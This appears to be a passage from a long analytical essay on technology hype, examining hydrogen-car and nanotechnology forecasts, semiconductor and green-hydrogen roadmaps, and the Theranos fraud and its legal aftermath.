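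Bush's promise is the hardest to judge. He made it in January 2003, in the speech that proposed $1.2 billion for research on hydrogen cars. Joseph Romm, a former energy official, describes the speech in *The Hype About Hydrogen*. A sixteen-year-old in California with rich parents could have had a hydrogen car in 2019, so the promise was literally true. But most listeners would have understood him to mean that such cars would be common, and he had little evidence for that.

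Five of the eight promises came from governments, which had become promoters of a technology they were supposed to judge.

### How a roadmap turns a hope into a plan

In April 2002 the Department of Energy invited some 200 experts to Washington to help write a national hydrogen roadmap. Many came from carmakers, fuel-cell firms and oil and gas companies. The department needed their expertise, since most people who understand fuel cells work in the field, but they would also receive the research money if the roadmap was hopeful.

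Planners set the targets by working backwards from what a fuel cell would have to cost to compete with a petrol engine. An engine cost $25 to $35 per kilowatt, and the $30 target is in the middle of that range. The figure was therefore a requirement, but it looks like a forecast when printed in a table beside the year 2015. A reader who would be sceptical of "fuel cells may one day be as cheap as engines" sees a specific figure and a date, and assumes that somebody has worked out how to get there.

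The targets also assumed production of 500,000 systems a year, as the department openly stated. In their best year so far, all the world's makers together sold about 4% of that number. Engineers could therefore come close to the target on paper while the price of an actual car stayed far higher. Mass production was supposed to make the cars cheap, but it depended on the cars already being cheap enough to sell widely.

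A roadmap is most persuasive when it cites past progress, describes a route to further progress, and connects the end of that route to a problem people care about. Hydrogen's promoters had all three. Costs were falling, laboratories had lists of improvements to try, and the car would help with both climate change and dependence on foreign oil. Linking the fuel cell to a whole hydrogen economy made it seem much more important, but also made the later disappointment worse.

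After Daimler named 2004, rivals had to respond, because a carmaker without a date looked as if it had fallen behind, whatever its engineers thought. Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found that the hype set off a race to develop the technology and another to make claims about it. The development race was a real benefit, since everyone had been waiting for someone else to move first, but companies could match a rival's claims much faster than its technology.

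In the next round, carmakers coordinated their dates openly. By the early 2010s, all the major companies planned launches for 2015 or 2016. According to the trade magazine Automotive Powertrain Technology International, they had agreed to launch together in a few regions, including California, Japan and Germany, so that each would have enough customers to justify building stations. This was a sensible answer to the deadlock and a much better use of a date than the scramble around 2004. Hyundai, Toyota and Honda started selling or leasing cars within a year or two of the target, but several other companies that had joined in the 2009 statement never did.

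When a roadmap's target is missed, planners usually move it. The Department of Energy moved its cost target of $30 per kilowatt from 2015 to 2017, then set a target of $40 for 2020 and made $30 an "ultimate" target with no date. Each revision was reasonable on its own, since plans should be updated. But nobody was penalized for having been wrong, and a newcomer who read only the latest edition would see falling costs and a target a few years away. Bakker concluded in his thesis that people working on hydrogen cars had largely caused the low expectations for them by 2011 by over-promising earlier. If so, the over-promising eventually harmed the whole field.

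### More talk where more people had to be persuaded

Hybrid cars, which add an electric motor and a battery to a petrol engine, appeared at about the same time as hydrogen cars. Some of the same companies developed both and promised lower emissions from each, but drivers could fill a hybrid at any petrol station. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (Budde, Alkemade and Hekkert, 2015) compared the two technologies, using patents to measure how much research carmakers did, press releases to measure how much they announced, and interviews with people in the industry. It found that the relation between research and publicity differed between the two, and concluded that companies have a strong incentive to raise expectations when an innovation depends on new infrastructure.

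This supports Joly's argument that promises matter most when a technology needs many other people to act. Toyota could start selling the Prius in 1997 without persuading oil companies to do anything. However, hybrids were also cheaper and much closer to being finished, and a company with a product to sell has less need to talk about the future. Two technologies are too few to separate these explanations.

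Other patent counts suggest that carmakers' laboratories took hybrids more seriously than the publicity for hydrogen implied. Hekkert and van den Hoed report that by 2000 nearly half of the industry's patents on alternative cars were for hybrids and about 35% were for fuel cells. By 2003 companies had tested around 100 fuel-cell concept cars, while annual hybrid sales would soon exceed 50,000. Hekkert and van den Hoed correctly saw that hybrids would weaken the case for hydrogen. They also noted that the industry no longer thought battery cars worth pursuing, which shows that even well-informed sceptics could tell little about which technology would eventually win.

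Fuel cells that supply heat and power to buildings had their own hype, which peaked in the German-language press in 2001. That year the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed 120 articles on fuel cells, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Coverage then dropped and forecasts became more modest, but development work carried on largely as before. People expected less of the fuel cell but still saw a need for cleaner and more local power. By then there were also regular conferences, research programmes and commitments that companies had made during the excitement. In 2003, the European Union assigned €2.8 billion to hydrogen and fuel-cell projects for the following decade.

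Bento reports that makers shipped a few hundred fuel cells in 2001 and an estimated 66,000 in 2013, mostly for buildings. More than 40,000 were running in Japanese homes by May 2013. The Japanese government subsidised those, so the numbers show that support lasted, but not that households would have paid the full price. Bakker and Budde likewise found that, across the field, disappointment did most damage where people had not turned high hopes into stable institutions and long-term commitments. Such commitments protect useful research and poor projects equally well from changes in fashion.

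### A roadmap that worked

Semiconductor makers published roadmaps too, and for decades they met their most important targets. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Twenty doublings over the next forty years would give about 2.4 billion, and in 2011 Intel was selling a chip with 2.6 billion.

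From the early 1990s the American chip industry wrote this expectation into a formal roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. As with hydrogen, the experts who set the targets worked for companies that would benefit, the dates put pressure on everyone, and no firm wanted to be a generation behind. Belief in the roadmap helped make it come true, because a company that made lenses or chemicals could invest years ahead, confident that chipmakers would be ready for its products.

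The difference lay mainly in the technology and its customers. Chips were already on sale, so revenue from each generation paid for the development of the next. Buyers could put a better chip into a computer without any change to the electricity grid. For a long time, making a transistor smaller also made it faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient. Fuel-cell engineers faced a trade-off, because using less platinum lowers the cost of a stack but can shorten its life.

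The chip roadmap was also more candid. It coloured a target red when nobody knew how to manufacture what the target called for, and some tables were mostly red a few years out. Because a new generation of chips came every two or three years, it was soon clear whether the targets had been right, and in the late 1990s the roadmap repeatedly brought them forward.

The same roadmap failed where these advantages were missing. The 2001 edition forecast that processors would run at more than 10 billion cycles a second by 2010, but excess heat held them to about 4 billion. Later editions forecast a move to larger silicon wafers, 450 millimetres across, in about 2012, but it never happened. Equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly every machine before chipmakers placed orders, and chipmakers would not commit before the machines existed. Hydrogen cars faced the same problem. Its appearance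 in an industry with an excellent record suggests that the need for several parties to invest together matters more than the planners' honesty or skill.

The semiconductor roadmap is also famous because it succeeded. Many industries, including the AI industry, have written roadmaps, and we can't assume that the typical one turns out as well as Moore's law did.

### Cars and trucks in 2026

By 2014 hydrogen cars were fashionable again. Battery cars were selling slowly, and in a KPMG survey cited by Bento, 69% of car industry respondents rated fuel-cell cars as important to the industry's future, compared with 59% for battery cars. In 2023 customers worldwide bought 14,415 hydrogen vehicles and about 17 million electric and hybrid ones, nearly 1,200 times as many. The UK Energy Research Centre discusses hydrogen cars' low sales in *Why Hydrogen Cars Are Being Outsold by Ferraris*.

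Toyota sold 212 Mirai cars in the United States in the first nine months of 2026, 35% more than a year earlier. The new model costs $53,170, including a $15,000 fuel card, and the only change is a new shade of black. Toyota now sells it only in California, which has all 37 of the mainland's remaining public hydrogen stations, roughly half as many as a year earlier. A group of owners sued Toyota in late 2025 because they could not travel far or easily resell their cars, so far without result. Station closures can lead to more closures, because they make the cars less useful, and the remaining stations lose money when there are fewer drivers.

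Heptinstall (2026), in *Is the 2027 Toyota Mirai the last chance for hydrogen?*, reports that Toyota is keeping the Mirai, despite poor sales, to collect data from everyday driving for use in commercial vehicles. This new purpose is the revised promise in Van Lente's cycle. The data may well be useful, but few people would have supported a network of public hydrogen stations to collect it.

Taxis seemed a promising way around the deadlock, because a fleet can refuel at a few stations in one city. Hype, a Parisian company, has operated around 1,000 hydrogen taxis since 2015, and the city has six stations as a result. Fortune (2025) reported that Hype was turning to battery cars.

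Hydrogen trucks are also selling poorly, even though trucks need long range and quick refuelling, which should favour hydrogen. World sales of fuel-cell trucks fell by 55% in the first half of 2026, to about 530, nearly all in China (Bergenson, 2026, *Global Fuel-Cell Truck Sales Plunge 55% as Battery-Electric Trucks Surge*). Sales of battery trucks reached 158,000 in the same six months. The IEA had projected in June that government policies, mainly in China and South Korea, would triple the number of hydrogen vehicles by 2030. Half a year of poor truck sales does not refute that, but the projection depends on government support, and South Korea is considering cuts to its hydrogen vehicle budget for 2027.

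New dates continue to appear. BMW has announced its first hydrogen fuel-cell car for 2028 and calls the technology the "missing piece" of clean transport, according to Chemistry World's *Is hydrogen the future for cars?*

### Green hydrogen and its missing projects

Cars matter much less in the current wave of enthusiasm for hydrogen. Governments and companies now want it mainly for fertiliser, steel, refineries and ships, where batteries or direct use of electricity are often impractical. They place most of their hopes on green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity in machines called electrolysers. The case for it is stronger than the case for hydrogen cars, because some of these users have few alternatives. But companies are again announcing dates, this time for opening plants, and researchers can check whether the plants open on time.

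Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025), in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, followed 190 projects that developers had scheduled to open in 2023. Their planned capacity fell from 4.3 gigawatts in 2021 to 2.6 in 2022 and 1.0 in 2023. Developers completed 0.3 gigawatts, 7% of the 2021 figure. The equivalent share for 2022 was 6%.

Early announcements did worse than 7%, a figure that includes projects added to the list later. Practically none of the capacity that developers had announced by 2021 opened on time. They delayed 86% of it, and the other 14% disappeared from the records. Of the capacity listed in 2022, 3% opened on time. Developers had not yet committed the money for many of these plants, and no project without a final investment decision in 2021 or 2022 met its 2023 date. Even among capacity that had a final investment decision or was under construction by 2022, only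 8% opened on schedule.

Odenweller and Ueckerdt point out that the pandemic, high electricity prices and rising interest rates made these bad years for any large project. A delayed plant may also still open, so the 7% measures only punctuality. The figures show that the dates were poor forecasts, but a date was an over-claim only if its developer had reason to know better. A company looking for customers and subsidies has an obvious motive to name an early year, but some developers may have underestimated how long permits and construction take.

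Solar panels and wind turbines have not had such high failure rates. Factories make them as standard units, and builders can add them a few at a time. The core of an electrolyser is also suitable for mass production, but engineers have to design much of the surrounding plant for each site. Customers are scarce too, since a steelmaker has to rebuild its works to use hydrogen and could then be stuck with an expensive fuel. Hydrogen producers and their potential customers depend on each other, much as filling stations and drivers do.

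While the projects for 2022 and 2023 were falling behind schedule, the capacity announced for 2030 nearly tripled over two years of updates, from 161 gigawatts to 422. Developers had taken 97% of that capacity no further than a concept or feasibility study. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that building all of it without a carbon price would take $1.3 trillion in subsidies, far more than governments have offered.

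Expectations for low-emissions hydrogen have since begun to fall. The IEA's figures include hydrogen made from natural gas if the producer captures the carbon dioxide. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the agency had cut its estimate of what announced projects could produce annually by 2030 from 49 million tonnes to 37 million. In 2026 the agency cut the estimate again, to 27 million. According to the IEA, developers had firmly committed to only 4.3 million tonnes, and it thought a little over 6 million was achievable. Production in 2025 was almost 1 million tonnes, a fifth more than the year before.

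Governments are also changing their targets. The IEA found that only China and the Netherlands are on course to meet their 2030 goals, and the Netherlands had recently lowered its goal.

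## Nanotechnology as one field worth a trillion dollars

Promoters of nanotechnology grouped work from chemistry, materials science, electronics and medicine into one field, then forecast the field's sales as though it were an industry. It was doubtful that this work formed a single technology. Promoters of hydrogen cars also over-claimed, but about the dates and costs of a product that everyone could identify.

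A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. The US government defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, where some materials become stronger, more reactive or a different colour. This definition is broad enough to include many proteins and the thinnest layers in a computer chip. A British expert panel put the lower limit at 0.2 nanometres, which is twice the width of a hydrogen atom and well within the scale of ordinary chemistry. The panel preferred the plural, "nanotechnologies". The National Academies' *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the American research programme, likewise states that nanotechnology "is not one type of technology with a defined use".

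### Why nobody had a reason to object

Rotolo and colleagues use nanotechnology as their example of a field whose coherence is overstated. Before a government will fund nanotechnology, they write, it must "believe" that nanotechnology is a "thing", and not a name some people give to a miscellaneous set of materials science projects. This is partly because a minister can ask a legislature to fund a programme with a name, a purpose and someone in charge, but can hardly ask it to fund a list of unrelated projects on small objects.

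Researchers had good reason to call their work nanotechnology. A chemist who studies catalysts, a materials scientist who studies coatings and an engineer who studies transistors each have a modest case for more money. Under a shared label, the chemist can point to the commercial success of chips and the engineer to hopes of treating cancer, and none of the three has to change an experiment. When two teams compete for one grant, one can gain by exposing the other's inflated claim. An inflated claim about nanotechnology helps everyone who uses the label, so a specialist who says that catalysts and transistors have little in common gives up a share of the money and gains nothing.

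Sociologists call a broad, open-ended promise of this kind an umbrella promise. *The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) describes how an umbrella promise makes a small project with a narrower promise seem important, and how progress on that project makes the umbrella promise more believable. A stain-resistant fabric could therefore pass as an early sign of the nanotechnology revolution, although it was no evidence that nanotechnology would help treat cancer.

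### A competition for a new national programme

Staff from several American agencies began meeting to discuss nanoscale research in 1996. In March 1999 Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), proposed a national initiative to the White House on their behalf. According to Roco's history of the programme for NSF, the proposal was an entry in a presidential competition for a new national research programme. Such a competition favours ideas that a president can explain briefly.

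Thomas Kalil, an economic adviser to President Bill Clinton, helped to organise the competition. In an interview with Karoub about five years later, he said he had wanted more support for the physical sciences and engineering, and wanted the United States to lead in a technology where no country was yet ahead. He also hoped to develop a "general purpose technology", one that affects most of the economy. The first motive would have applied equally well to the same research under another name.

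NSF had long made such a case. Gallo (2009) traces its approach to the agency's weak position when Congress founded it in 1950. NSF learned to argue that basic science benefits society and to win supporters by paying for research facilities. It used both methods for the new initiative, whose website promised "a Revolution in Technology and Industry".

Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the California Institute of Technology in January 2000. He proposed raising annual spending from $270 million to $495 million, according to *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, an article by Kalil and the science adviser Neal Lane in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The first budget came to $464 million. Clinton spoke of fitting the Library of Congress into a device the size of a sugar cube, but he said some goals might take twenty years or more.

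The initiative coordinates the agencies that fund nanotechnology research but, as the National Academies' *A Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* points out, funds none itself. Its budget is the sum of whatever those agencies classify as nanotechnology, so the total can rise when an agency starts new work or reclassifies old work. NASA's recent figures, for example, include projects from its science directorate that it had not reported in earlier years. The official spending chart leaves out $2.9 billion that a medical emergency agency classified as nanotechnology in 2020. Including it would have more than doubled that year's total.

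### Where the trillion came from

The forecast of a $1 trillion market by 2015 came from a workshop that NSF held in September 2000 and wrote up the following March. The total combined expected effects on whole industries, including about $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for semiconductors and $180 billion for pharmaceuticals. Chipmakers were already approaching 100 nanometres and would have kept shrinking their transistors without any initiative, so a large part of the forecast nanotechnology market was the existing chip market.

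People soon repeated the number without the method. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* quotes the consultancy Cientifica, which observed in 2007 that the number had appeared in everything "from funding applications to government policy documents". Cientifica also wrote that NSF had predicted 200 million jobs, which is almost certainly a slip for 2 million, since 200 million would mean sales of only $5,000 per worker. *A Map of the Nanoworld*, by Munshi, Kurian and colleagues, reports that a 2003 business book promised products worth a trillion dollars within a decade in the United States alone, although NSF's forecast was for the whole world.

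Later forecasts were higher. In 2004 the advisory firm Lux Research predicted that products containing nanotechnology would bring in $2.6 trillion in 2014, or 15% of the world's manufacturing output. Assembly's *Nanotech Frontiers* reported that this would be ten times the revenue of biotechnology. Cientifica forecast $2.95 trillion for 2015, or $1.5 trillion without semiconductors, so including semiconductors nearly doubled the total. Process Engineering's *Nano market to recover from failings* (2008) reported that by October 2008 Lux was predicting $3.1 trillion for 2015. By 2010 Lux had lowered this forecast to $2.4 trillion, a figure the National Nanotechnology Initiative put on its website.

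Lux told the Senate Commerce Committee that nanotechnology was "not a new industry or market" but a set of technologies that other industries use, and gave the $2.6 trillion projection in the same testimony. A careful reader could have worked out what the projection counted, but most people saw only the number.

### Counting a refrigerator three ways

One of the early products was a refrigerator with an antimicrobial coating. Suppose an ordinary model costs $1,000, the coated one costs $1,110, and the nanoparticles in the coating cost the manufacturer $2. The value of nanotechnology in this refrigerator could then be counted as the full price of $1,110, the premium of $110, or the $2 of nanoparticles. These figures are invented, but the 11% premium matches the average that Lux reported in *Nano World* (2006). Lux's estimates for 2005 allow the same three counts for all such products combined.

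| What one counts | One refrigerator | All products in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| The nanomaterial | $2 | $413 million |
| The extra that buyers pay | $110 | About $3 billion |
| The full price | $1,110 | More than $30 billion |

The middle figure for all products is a rough calculation from the average premium. (If prices are 11% higher than they would otherwise be, the premium makes up 0.11/1.11, or about a tenth, of sales.)

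The forecasts counted the full price of products containing nanomaterials, which in 2005 was more than seventy times the value of the materials. The ratio can be much larger, as in Cientifica's own example of a $100 dose of a drug containing ten cents' worth of nanomaterial. Nanowerk compared this with pigments. Manufacturers sold perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion worth of them a year in the United States, and nobody added the price of every painted or printed object to that market. If the same pigments had been ground finely enough to count as nanomaterials, the forecasters' method would have put the market at hundreds of billions of dollars.

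Counting only the material understates nanotechnology's contribution, because a cheap ingredient can make a product much more useful. The premium is a better measure, but it can't be calculated for products that have no ordinary version, such as modern phones, which nobody sells with 1990 transistors. For most of the goods in the early lists, the full price greatly overstated the contribution. If the 11% premium had still applied in 2014, Lux's $2.6 trillion would have included about $260 billion of added value.

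The choice mattered to investors. Nanowerk describes a sales pitch in which a small company needs only 0.1% of a trillion-dollar market to earn $1 billion. But that market included products such as refrigerators and drugs, which a company that made nanomaterials could not sell. Lux expected sales of basic nanomaterials to reach $13 billion in 2014, and 0.1% of that is $13 million.

### How the forecast came true

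In February 2014 NSF announced that the world had passed its target two years early. It relied on a Lux survey that put revenue from nanotechnology products at $339 billion in 2010, $731 billion in 2012 and over $1 trillion in 2013, according to Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*. NSF added that people had challenged the original estimate because such products were unknown in 2000.

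It is hard to conclude from these figures that anything tripled in three years. Chip features had by then been smaller than 100 nanometres for about a decade, so an estimate that counted products at full price could include almost any advanced electronic device. A report that Nanowerk (2010) covered counted only nanomaterials, tools and devices, and forecast $26 billion for 2015, about a fortieth of NSF's $1 trillion. The National Academies, discussing Lux's earlier work, called the basis for such estimates "very modest".

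The forecast was right by its own method of counting, but it was still an overclaim. An ordinary listener in 2001 would have understood a trillion-dollar market to mean a trillion dollars of new business, and NSF had little evidence for that. A forecast that includes every product that uses a technology is also very hard to get wrong if the technology ends up in something expensive.

### Old work and tiny robots

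Munshi and colleagues gave the most direct contemporary account of relabelling in 2005. They write that researchers who depended on government and industry for money had learned to align their work with "the latest terms in vogue". They say many advances that would have come from normal research were credited to nanotechnology because engineers had reduced some dimension to around 100 nanometres. Their examples include cosmetics with ultrafine clay, plastics reinforced with carbon fibres and denser computer chips. They also report anecdotally that scientists who could not or would not "nanofy" their work were contemptuous of the hype.

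One of the four, Akhlesh Lakhtakia, was an engineering scientist who knew these laboratories first-hand. But the paper does not count relabelled projects, and it lists Lakhtakia's own speciality, sculptured thin films, among the nanotechnology that deserves admiration. It shows that informed people saw relabelling at the time, but not whether relabelling accounted for a tenth of the field or most of it. An audit of the same laboratories' grant titles before and after 2000 would be better evidence.

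The boldest promises were about machines. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman imagined writing an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin, and in 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea of building objects molecule by molecule. Popular writers later described robots the size of a blood cell that would clear arteries and even end old age. Clinton quoted Feynman on arranging atoms one by one when he asked for the money in 2000. But NSF's workshop that year dismissed the idea that such radical nanotechnology would arrive soon, and most early products were improved versions of familiar goods.

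The same machines frightened people. If a tiny robot could build anything, it might build copies of itself until it had consumed the world, an outcome known as "grey goo". The field could not easily distance itself from these dangers because it had benefited from the robots' appeal. Drexler protested that the easiest and most efficient systems would lack the abilities needed to run out of control. Munshi and colleagues noticed scientific commentators warning against hype, possibly to prevent a public backlash against research funding.

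A less dramatic risk did deserve attention. In 2004 two British academies warned that nanoparticles might enter the body by the same routes that doctors hoped to use for medicines, and that toxicologists had done little research on the particles. American agencies spent $2.25 billion on nanotechnology in 2024, of which about $54 million went to "responsible development", the category that includes safety research.

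### What the label built

Defenders of the initiative can reply that nanotechnology became more of a single field because people expected it to be one and funded it accordingly. By 2005 at least 25 printed journals were devoted wholly or largely to it, and learned societies had set up groups for it. Agencies built shared laboratories where a chemist and a chip designer could use the same electron microscope, and gave small companies just over $2.7 billion in nanotechnology awards from 2004 on.

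The reply is reasonable, but journals and conferences are weak evidence of scientific unity. Rotolo and colleagues list them among the signs that a technology has become coherent, but a large enough budget can produce them for almost any label. The shared laboratories are better evidence, because researchers with quite different aims need the same expensive instruments to see and shape matter at this scale, and would have needed them whatever the programme was called.

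Some of the results are plainly real. The Food and Drug Administration has raised its nanotechnology spending from just under $8 million a year to more than $11 million, partly because companies are sending it more medical products that use nanotechnology to review. It is harder to say how many of the results the initiative caused. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) credits the United States with multiple Nobel Prizes since the programme's authorisation. The government's latest annual report celebrates the 2025 chemistry prize for metal organic frameworks, porous crystals that can store gases or draw water from air. American agencies did support one winner, Omar Yaghi. But the same report dates the discovery of these crystals to the late 1980s, over a decade before the initiative, so chemists could claim the prize with at least as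 much justification.

### Graphene, a narrower label

Graphene had no such problem of definition because it is a single material. Physicists in Manchester isolated it in 2004, and Alvial-Palavicino describes it as a scientific discovery that others turned into a commodity. Its promoters had less room to exaggerate what it was than what it would do, and the forecasts were correspondingly smaller. BCC Research's *2013 Nanotechnology Research Review* projected a market of almost $195 million by 2018 and $1.3 billion by 2023. This was a bold forecast for a material with few sales, but anyone with the producers' accounts could check it.

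Even so, sellers used the word "graphene" loosely. Kauling and colleagues tested samples from 60 producers for *The Worldwide Graphene Flake Production* (2018) and found that most companies were selling fine flakes of graphite, the material in pencils. They could establish this in a laboratory because graphene has a precise definition. No comparable test can show that a product such as a refrigerator doesn't belong in the nanotechnology market.

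### The initiative in 2026

American agencies spent an estimated $2.12 billion on nanotechnology in 2025. For 2026 the White House requested $1.45 billion, a cut of nearly a third, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). Including that request, the total since 2001 is almost $47 billion. The request would cut nanotechnology funding at NSF, which had done most to create the initiative, from $404 million to $131 million, and raise it at the defence department from $361 million to $394 million.

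Congress did not cut NSF's research account as a whole, so the nanotechnology programmes may have done better than the White House proposed. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, puts the account at $7.18 billion in both 2024 and 2026, although the traditional research directorates lost 16% as money moved within the agency.

The trillion-dollar figure is no longer prominent. The executive summary of the 2026 report gives no market total. It argues that artificial intelligence, quantum computing and semiconductors all depend on nanoscale research. This is true of chips at least, and it attaches the older label to newer, more fashionable ones. Repeating the count today, using the full price of products that contain nanotechnology, would mean including nearly every phone, laptop and data-centre processor, so the total would mostly measure the electronics industry.

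In 2025 the National Academies recommended that Congress renew the programme, rename it the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure, and direct it towards maintaining and expanding shared instruments, staff and laboratories. The initiative was still considering the advice in April 2026.

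## Theranos and the legal line between promotion and fraud

Theranos was a Californian company that claimed to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003, after leaving college in her second year, and by 2014 investors valued it at $9 billion. Its main claim was about a single machine, so it was much easier to check than a trillion-dollar forecast for nanotechnology. A competent outsider could have checked the claim with some blood samples and free access to the laboratory, but Theranos made sure that hardly anyone got that access.

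### What the machine did

Large laboratories use several kinds of machine because different blood tests need different chemistry. Theranos's early device did only immunochemistry, which uses antibodies to detect substances in the blood, and handled one sample at a time. From 2009 the company worked on a successor, the miniLab, meant to combine several methods in one box. The miniLab was still unfinished in September 2013, when Theranos began testing customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens, so the company used the Edison, a version of the older device, and altered other manufacturers' machines to accept finger-prick samples.

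The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018), which regulates investments, described this arrangement in a civil complaint against Holmes and the company. At its peak, the Edison ran 12 of the more than 200 tests that Theranos offered. The altered machines ran another 50 to 60. For the rest, Theranos used the same kinds of equipment as other laboratories or sent the samples elsewhere. It never used the miniLab on a patient's blood.

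The table compares Theranos's main claims with the facts. They come from the complaint and from an appeals court's summary of the trial evidence, reprinted in the Ninth Circuit's *Appendix* (2026).

| When | Audience | Claim | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Walgreens | The miniLab could do about 90% of a large laboratory's tests | It was unfinished |
| 2013–14 | Investors | The US military used the device on the battlefield | It took part in a burn study, and three contracts brought in about $300,000 |
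| 2013–14 | Investors | Drug companies had validated the technology | Holmes had put their logos on favourable reports herself |
| June 2014 | Readers of *Fortune* | Theranos bought no analysers from other companies | It ran most of its tests on them |
| 2014 | Investors | Revenue would pass $100 million that year | It was little more than $100,000 |
| Late 2014 | Investors | Tests would be available in 800 or 900 Walgreens stores by the end of 2015 | The expansion had stalled |
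| 2013–15 | Investors | Approval from the Food and Drug Administration was voluntary | Its officials had told Holmes that approval was necessary |

Theranos's claims about the range of its tests had some basis, since its chemists developed about 300 for small blood samples. But only twelve ran on the Edison, and they were unreliable. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, testified that about one in four quality checks failed. Kingshuk Das, a later laboratory director, concluded that every result from the Edison might have affected a patient, and Theranos eventually voided them all. One woman received a positive HIV result that two later tests contradicted.

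### How Theranos avoided being checked

Many visitors thought they had seen the device work. Staff pricked their fingers in a room with an Edison or a miniLab, which then ran a "null protocol" that only looked like a test, while other employees tested some of the samples on other companies' machines. Before the Walgreens launch, Holmes had miniLabs lined up in a room of the clinical laboratory and led the chain's executives past them. When potential investors tried the service in a shop, she had employees remove from their orders any tests that Theranos could not do with a finger-prick.

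Theranos's guests watched one machine but got results from another, whereas visitors to a motor show at least see the prototype on display.

The same substitution also weakened proficiency testing, which laboratories must undergo so that outsiders can judge their accuracy neutrally. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran these tests on other companies' machines while it tested patients on its own machines. In a companion complaint against Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, the SEC (2018) alleged that he had the laboratory use code names for the other companies' machines so that even other employees would not know about them.

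Holmes testified that the alterations to those machines were trade secrets. Young companies have reason to fear imitation, as Dean Kamen did with the Segway, but secrecy also hid the Edison's failures from the people paying for it.

The drug company Pfizer did ask Theranos hard questions. Its representative thought the answers were evasive, and the two companies did no meaningful business after 2008. Later investors heard nothing of this, but they saw Pfizer's logo on one of the favourable reports.

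Theranos's board made such questions seem less necessary. According to Courthouse News, former secretary of state George Shultz was an early champion of the company, and General James Mattis, who later became secretary of defence, joined the board after Shultz told him about its products. Their careers in diplomacy and the military had not prepared them to judge a blood test. The board also had little power over Holmes. In early 2014 she persuaded the board and shareholders to create shares with 100 votes each for her alone. She then held more than 99% of the votes while owning just over half of the company.

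Walgreens was worried about missing out on a deal with Theranos, according to *Bad Blood* (2018) by John Carreyrou, whose articles in the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the startup in October 2015. A laboratory consultant working for Walgreens asked to see Theranos's laboratory and to compare its results with a hospital's. Theranos refused, and the consultant urged caution. A Walgreens executive answered that they could not risk letting their rival CVS sign a deal for something that turned out to be real. Walgreens's contract with Theranos then reassured investors, who assumed that such a large chain had checked the technology.

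Holmes also sent potential investors a binder that included flattering articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, *Wired* and *Fortune*, reports carrying drug companies' logos, and a map of Walgreens stores. Nearly all of these apparent endorsements from respectable sources depended on what Holmes had said.

### The money and the verdicts

In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that Theranos had $15 million in cash. The company was spending up to $2 million a week, so the money could run out in less than two months. Over the next two years Theranos raised more than $700 million. At its peak, investors valued the company at nearly $90,000 for each dollar of annual revenue.

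After Carreyrou's articles, federal inspectors found problems in the laboratory that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos closed its laboratories in 2016 and dissolved in 2018. Holmes settled the SEC's case in March 2018 without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the SEC's press release, *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), she paid $500,000, gave up 18.9 million shares and her control of the company, and accepted a ten-year ban on running a public company.

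Prosecutors then charged Holmes and Balwani with defrauding investors and patients. Holmes's trial began in 2021 with twelve counts, one of which the government dropped. The jury decided the other eleven as follows:

- It convicted her of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three investors who bought shares in 2014.
- It acquitted her of all four remaining charges involving patients.
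- It could not agree on three charges involving investors who bought shares in 2013.

Holmes's acquittals do not mean that the tests were accurate. A different jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts. Patients had mostly dealt with advertisements and shops, and the evidence linked him to buying the advertisements and delivering wrong results.

The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison, the shortest term in the recommended range, and she began serving it on 30 May 2023, according to InvestmentNews' *Federal court cuts Holmes sentence after finding no investor suffered hardship*. Balwani got 155 months. Together they owe $452 million in restitution, $397 million of it to twelve investors and the rest to Walgreens and the supermarket chain Safeway, another early partner.

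The appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025. It agreed with the defendants that some former employees had given testimony reserved for expert witnesses, but thought this had not changed the outcome. In Holmes's case, the judges pointed out that prosecutors could prove the lies about revenue, the military and the drug companies without showing that the Edison was unreliable.

Holmes asked for clemency in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). In March the trial judge took a year off her term under a newer rule for first-time offenders, leaving ten and a quarter years. Bloomberg Law's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets a Year Knocked Off Her Prison Term* (2026) quotes him as saying the reduction "does not diminish the enormity of Holmes's crimes". She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August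 2027, according to WPXI's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027* (2026). Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* reports that the Supreme Court has refused to hear Balwani's appeal.

### Praise, forecasts and facts

American law treats a company's statements differently depending on whether they are vague praise, forecasts or claims about the present. Three sentences Theranos might have said to an investor in December 2014 illustrate the difference. The first was a real slogan, and the others condense things it told investors.

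Theranos's slogan "One tiny drop changes everything" is what lawyers call puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. However much it excites people, it is not fraud, because nothing could show it to be false.

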